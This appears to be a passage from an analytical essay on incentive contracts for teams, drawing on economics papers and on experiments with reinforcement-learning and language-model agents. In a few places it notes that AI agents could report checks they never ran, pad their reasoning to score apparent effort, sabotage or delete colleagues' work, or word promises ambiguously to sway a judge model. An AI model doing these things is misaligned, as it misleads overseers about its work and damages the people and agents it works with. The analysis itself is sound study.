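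The anti-sharer does no productive work. In a team of n agents, it receives the team's output and pays each of the other n − 1 agents the full value of that output, so with three or more agents it loses money on every extra unit. With two agents it breaks even on extra output, so it gains nothing from its own effort. The other members have full incentives and choose the best effort levels available to a team with one idle member.

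In the running example, the anti-sharer exerts 0, the other agent exerts 1, and the net gain is 0.5. An equal split does better, at 1.11. The comparison changes in larger teams. If the agents' efforts simply add up and each costs e²/2, the team keeps the following fractions of the efficient gain:

| Agents | Equal split | Anti-sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 56% | 67% |
| 4 | 44% | 75% |
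| 10 | 19% | 90% |

Kirstein and Cooter found that an equal split works better than anti-sharing when members' efforts are strong complements, because the idle member's missing effort makes everyone else's less valuable. If the team produces nothing unless every member works, anti-sharing produces nothing. They recommend giving the idle role to the least productive member, counting that member's effect on the others' productivity. *Anti-Sharing as a Theory of Partnerships and Firms* suggests the scheme may help explain why firms have senior or managing partners.

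In a team of AI agents, an obvious candidate for the anti-sharer would be a coordinator that does little of the task itself. But in a team of four, the anti-sharer loses 2 for every unit of output the others produce. In Kirstein and Cooter's model, the anti-sharer can choose only its own effort. A coordinator that also assigns jobs or merges the results could gain by obstructing the others. The same conflict arises in training if the coordinator's reward has this form.

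### Random penalties

Rasmusen found that a team can keep its budget balanced and still get full effort if its members are risk-averse. When output is low under a "scapegoat" contract, one randomly chosen member pays a large fine to the others. Under a "massacre" contract, everyone pays except one randomly chosen member, who collects everything.

Suppose four agents should produce 8 but produce only 7.9, and no agent can pay more than 10. Under a scapegoat contract, one agent chosen at random pays 10 and the other three receive 5.97 each. Under a massacre contract, three agents chosen at random pay 10 each and the fourth receives 37.9. The payments add up to 7.9 in both cases. Each agent's average payment is 1.975, barely below the 2 it would have received for full output, so an agent that cares only about its average payment would hardly mind. A risk-averse agent would strongly dislike either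 lottery, and the massacre is the riskier one. Rasmusen proved that if any budget-balanced contract gets efficient effort from a team of such agents, the massacre contract does too.

Other equilibria can remain, and all the members would still prefer to cancel the lottery before it takes place. Rasmusen proposes holding it automatically as soon as output is known, because the winners will then block any renegotiation. If output takes time to appear, the team can draw the names earlier, after the members have chosen their efforts. Only a member that had slacked would have a reason to object.

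These contracts are a poor fit for most trained agents. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a random penalty creates the same incentive as a fixed payment with the same average. A designer would first have to train the agents to avoid risk.

### Checking effort directly

If somebody can observe what each agent does, pay can depend on that as well as on the team's output. In the running example, suppose a monitor pays each agent 2.5 unless a check shows that the agent's effort was below 2. An agent that does nothing saves 2 and risks losing 2.5, so the monitor has to check each agent at least 80% of the time. If each check costs 0.30, checking both agents at that rate costs 0.48 on average and reduces the net gain from 2 to 1.52, which is still more than the 1.11 from an equal split. The equal split is better once a check costs more than about 0.56.

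Larger penalties reduce the cost of checking because checks can be less frequent. If an agent caught slacking loses its pay and also owes 7.5, checking 20% of the time is enough, at a total cost of 0.12. But the agent has to be able to pay the penalty, and a check that wrongly finds slacking does more harm.

The monitor needs incentives too, because on a fixed salary it gains nothing from checking. In Alchian and Demsetz's theory, as Kirstein and Cooter summarise it, the monitor is a team member who keeps whatever remains after paying the others. In this example that would be 6 − 5 = 1, minus the cost of checks, so the monitor has a stake in output. But once it is confident that both agents are working, it can save money by not checking, and if the agents realise this, they will slack. The monitor therefore has to commit to a rate of checking, which is easier for a program that picks checks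 at random than for a human supervisor.

A monitor that keeps any pay it withholds can also gain 2.5 by falsely accusing an agent. Rasmusen's discussion of imperfect observation suggests a safeguard, which is to penalise someone only when output is low. If output depends only on effort, full output proves that everybody worked, so records of individual effort are needed only to decide who pays after a shortfall. AI agents leave logs that somebody can examine after a failure, so a successful team would need no checks. The safeguard weakens when luck affects output, because a team can then fail although everybody worked.

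During training, an agent can exploit a monitor's errors even if the monitor has no interests of its own. If the agent's reward depends on a score for apparent effort, it can learn to write longer reasoning or report checks it never ran, without colluding with anyone.

### Nearly full effort with a balanced budget

The nearly efficient partnerships in Legros and Matthews's *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships* (1992, published in 1993) depend on one partner occasionally slacking on purpose, which makes it possible to tell who is responsible for some shortfalls.

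Legros's thesis uses the two-agent model with g = 0, in which full effort is 1 each and the net gain is 1. In his example both partners vary their effort, but only one needs to. Suppose agent 1 exerts effort of 1 on 99% of tasks and none on the rest, while agent 2 always exerts 1. Output is then usually 2 and occasionally 1, and it can fall below 1 only if agent 2 has slacked.

The contract works as follows:

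1. If output y is at least 1, agent 1 receives 0.5 + (y − 1)²/2 and agent 2 receives the rest. When agent 2 exerts 1, this refunds agent 1's cost exactly, so agent 1 has no reason to prefer one effort level to another.
2. If output is below 1, agent 2 pays a large fine to agent 1, who also keeps the output.
3. Without the fine, agent 2 would do best with an effort of about one half, which would gain it about 0.25. If it slacks at all, agent 1 has a 1% chance of being idle and the fine then applies. A fine of 25 is therefore enough to deter it.

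The fines must grow as the lapses become rarer:

| How often agent 1 does nothing | Fraction of the efficient gain kept | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 99.5% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 99.95% | 250 |

An equal split would keep 75%. Nobody pays the fine in equilibrium, but the threat is credible only if agent 2 is able to pay it. Legros concluded that a firm does not need a monitor or an outside owner just to overcome free-riding.

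The payments always add up to output, so there is no outsider who could bribe the partners or be exploited by them. But agent 1 collects 25 whenever output falls below 1, so it would profit from secretly deleting agent 2's work if it could. The model assumes that an agent can only add to output, which rules this out.

The contract is also fragile in training. Because agent 1 earns the same whether it works or not, its reward doesn't keep it idle exactly 1% of the time. Agent 2's slacking no longer leads to a fine if agent 1 drifts towards always working, and the team loses half its output if agent 1 drifts towards never working. Legros describes an alternative in which a device privately tells each partner what to do. A designer could build such a device, but agent 1 would still have no incentive to obey it.

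### Peer bonuses for sharing information

Agents may also withhold information. Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo (2017), in *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams*, use the example of specialist doctors treating a patient. A haematologist may know that a neurological test is unnecessary but have little reason to say so, because the neurologist would bear the cost of the test.

Suppose the test would add 2 to the team's value and cost the neurologist 3, and each doctor receives half the value. The haematologist gains 1 by letting the test go ahead, although the team loses 1. Garicano and colleagues propose that each member pay the same share of its colleagues' effort costs as it receives of the team's output. If the test went ahead, the haematologist would then owe the neurologist 1.5 and lose 0.5 overall, so it would reveal what it knows.

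Each member's payoff becomes a fixed share of the team's surplus, as under the refund of recorded costs described earlier.

Here, though, no court enforces the bonuses. The members can see one another's efforts but cannot prove them to anybody else, so a member pays only if staying in the team is worth more than the money it would save by leaving. Garicano and colleagues write this condition as

bonus owed ≤ (1/r) × (what the member expects per period − what it could earn elsewhere)

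where r is the interest rate. If the team is worth 0.2 more per period than the alternative and r is 10%, a member will pay up to 2.

The temptation to break the agreement is strongest for a member that did little while its colleagues did a lot. If several members tend to be busy at the same time, their bonuses largely cancel out, and shared ownership works best. If their workloads vary independently, a single owner works better, and it should be the member that works hardest, because the team would otherwise owe that member the largest bonuses.

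Agents brought together for a single task have no future dealings to protect, so an operator would have to enforce the bonuses. Garicano and colleagues show that such bonuses are not enough if effort costs are private. Each member would report its costs honestly only if it received the whole surplus, and the team would again need an outsider to balance the budget.

### A principal who keeps the remainder

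Most work on multi-agent contracts assumes a principal who owns the result and wants to maximize profit after paying the agents. Such a principal removes the team's budget balance, since payments to the agents no longer have to add up to the value of the result. But the principal has little reason to pay for full effort if it cannot charge the agents a fee.

In the running example, suppose a principal pays each agent a share α of V and keeps the rest. The principal's profit is highest when α is about 28%. Each agent then exerts effort of about 0.32, less than half its effort under an equal split with no principal. The principal earns 0.31, and the net gain to all three is about 0.59 out of a possible 2.

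Dasaratha and colleagues worked out how such a principal should divide pay when one agent's effort changes another's incentives. At the best contract, the product of three quantities is the same for every agent that receives incentive pay:

- the agent's productivity, meaning how much a little more effort from it raises the team's performance
- its centrality, a measure of how far a change in its effort spreads through its colleagues' responses
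- the value it places on a little more money

If the product is higher for one agent than for another, the principal gains by moving some pay to the first agent.

Spreading pay evenly tends to work better when agents' efforts are complements, while concentrating it on the more productive agents tends to work better when they are substitutes. The two-agent model shows the same pattern even though its agents are identical. With complements (g = 0.5), equal shares earn the principal 0.31, while paying only one agent earns at most 0.25. With substitutes (g = −0.5), paying one agent still earns 0.25, but equal shares earn at most 0.21, so the principal does better to leave one agent unpaid and idle. Dasaratha and colleagues also find cases in which a principal should reward a tightly connected group strongly and give many others no incentive pay.

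Calculating these shares takes detailed knowledge of the team, and agents may have options the principal never thought of. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017) therefore compares contracts by their worst result across every set of additional actions the agents might have.

A tournament does badly by this standard. Suppose the agent with the higher output wins a bonus, and each agent has a way to win at the other's expense that takes no effort, such as claiming or ruining the other's work. Suppose also that nothing gets produced if both do this. Dai and Toikka show that sabotage by both is then the only equilibrium, so the principal pays the bonus and gets no output. A monitor might create the same risk if it pays for relative effort. This equilibrium doesn't require collusion, so agents that learn separately can reach it too.

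Dai and Toikka prove that a contract with a good guarantee must make the agents' payments rise and fall together in fixed proportion. Fixed shares of the result's value give the best guarantee both for a team that divides everything and for a principal who keeps the remainder. An agent with a fixed share cannot gain by lowering the total, but it still underinvests. The guarantee is above zero only if the team is productive enough to make up for that underinvestment.

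### Learning agents that sign contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let reinforcement-learning agents agree on binding transfers of reward before a game began. One agent proposed a contract and any other could veto it. After signing, the agents could still act as they liked, but the contract changed their rewards.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets −3. If a contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, a lone defector and its victim each get −1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Both players prefer to sign the contract because it raises their result from −2 to −1.

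Another of their games is closer to the effort problem. Each of N agents invests up to 1 unit, and the group divides 1.2 times the total equally. With eight agents, an investor gets back only 0.15 per unit, so a selfish agent invests nothing, although everybody would gain 0.2 if all invested fully. The contract makes each agent pay the others θ for every unit it fails to invest, and full investment is its best choice if θ is at least 0.85. The payments sum to zero, so the budget stays balanced. Holmström's theorem does not rule this out because the contract depends on each agent's investment as well as on the total.

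Christoffersen and colleagues proved that with a wide enough choice of contracts and everything observable, every equilibrium in which agents make no empty threats gives the highest total reward. They compared contracts with selfish training, with voluntary gifts of reward, and with a single controller trained to run all the agents. Each test used two, four or eight agents and five training runs:

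- In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts reached the best joint result at all three group sizes. Selfish training and gifts did far worse.
- In a version of Clean Up, standard training with contracts worked for two agents but fell behind with more. The agents had trouble learning how to respond to each contract, so early estimates of a contract's value were unreliable.
- A revised method, MOCA, had agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning which to propose and accept. In the more complex games it matched or beat the single controller in almost every case. In the investment game, it did worse than standard training with contracts.
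- In a two-agent apple-harvesting game, selfish training did best, because the agents had enough room to stay out of each other's way.

The researchers decided in advance what each contract would reward, such as cleaning a piece of waste, and left the agents to settle a single number. In a real task, deciding what to reward is much of the work. Willis and colleagues noted in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) that a contract covering joint actions may have to list what everybody should do in every situation.

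The right to reject a contract gives agents only limited protection, because the proposer can in theory demand a signing payment that leaves the others no better off than without a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could ask for a payment of 1, which would leave it with 0 and its partner with −2. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve this. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the outcome can then be inefficient, because an agent may choose a contract that improves its position when another agent proposes the next one.

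### A principal that learns the terms

In other experiments, a separate principal learns which contracts to offer. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a principal to maximise the total reward of two agents in the Coin Game, in which players collect coloured coins from a grid. It then tested the principal's contracts on agents trained from scratch, which is a stricter test because a principal can come to depend on the behaviour of the agents it learned with.

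*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) used a version of a coin game in which a coin is worth 1 if it matches the player's colour and 0.2 otherwise, multiplied by the player's skill. The system collapsed when the principal learned its contracts greedily. A method that also took fairness into account kept total reward very high and divided it almost equally.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) tested a principal that chose among 21 possible shares to offer an agent, which solved maths problems using Llama 3.2 language models of 1 or 3 billion parameters. After 3,000 episodes, the principal settled on a share close to the theoretical optimum. The test had only one agent, so it did not involve free-riding. The agent had also stopped learning before the principal began. An agent that was still learning might discover that refusing low shares leads to better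 offers.

### Contracts written by language models

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), language models write their own contract terms. Two players cross a 4-by-4 board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue ones, and each has 2 green chips for the start and goal squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip; otherwise it gets nothing.

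On some boards, the red player can finish alone but the blue player needs at least one red chip. Red scores 70 by taking a shortest route, or 65 if it gives up a chip. That chip can raise blue's score from 0 to 75. Red has no reason to help for free, but it gains if blue promises it 10 points for reaching the goal.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards, each playing against a copy of itself. In one version of the game, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves and then break the promise. The experiment added three kinds of binding contract:

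| Contract | What the players agree | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coded trade | Which squares each will pay for | Automatically; a player that cannot pay scores 0 |
| Written trade | The same, in ordinary language | A judge model rereads the negotiation at each turn |
| Coded points | Up to 20 points for reaching the goal | Automatically, at the end |

The models did poorly on the unequal boards without contracts, and the contracts they negotiated could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. A player that breaks the coded trade loses everything, but its partner receives no compensation. The written version depends on how the judge reads it. Wyse and colleagues found their judge highly accurate, but players with more at stake would have reason to word their promises ambiguously.

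Language models also seem to prefer enforceable contracts. Malenfant describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues (2025) in which models acting as principals could offer incentive, trust or bonus contracts to models that chose how much costly effort to make. The principals favoured enforceable incentive contracts over trust contracts, and more deliberation brought the models' behaviour closer to what economic theory predicts.

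Even an enforceable contract does nothing if the agent does not respond to it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how much an agent's behaviour changes when the contract's terms change, instead of assuming that the agent will choose its best response.
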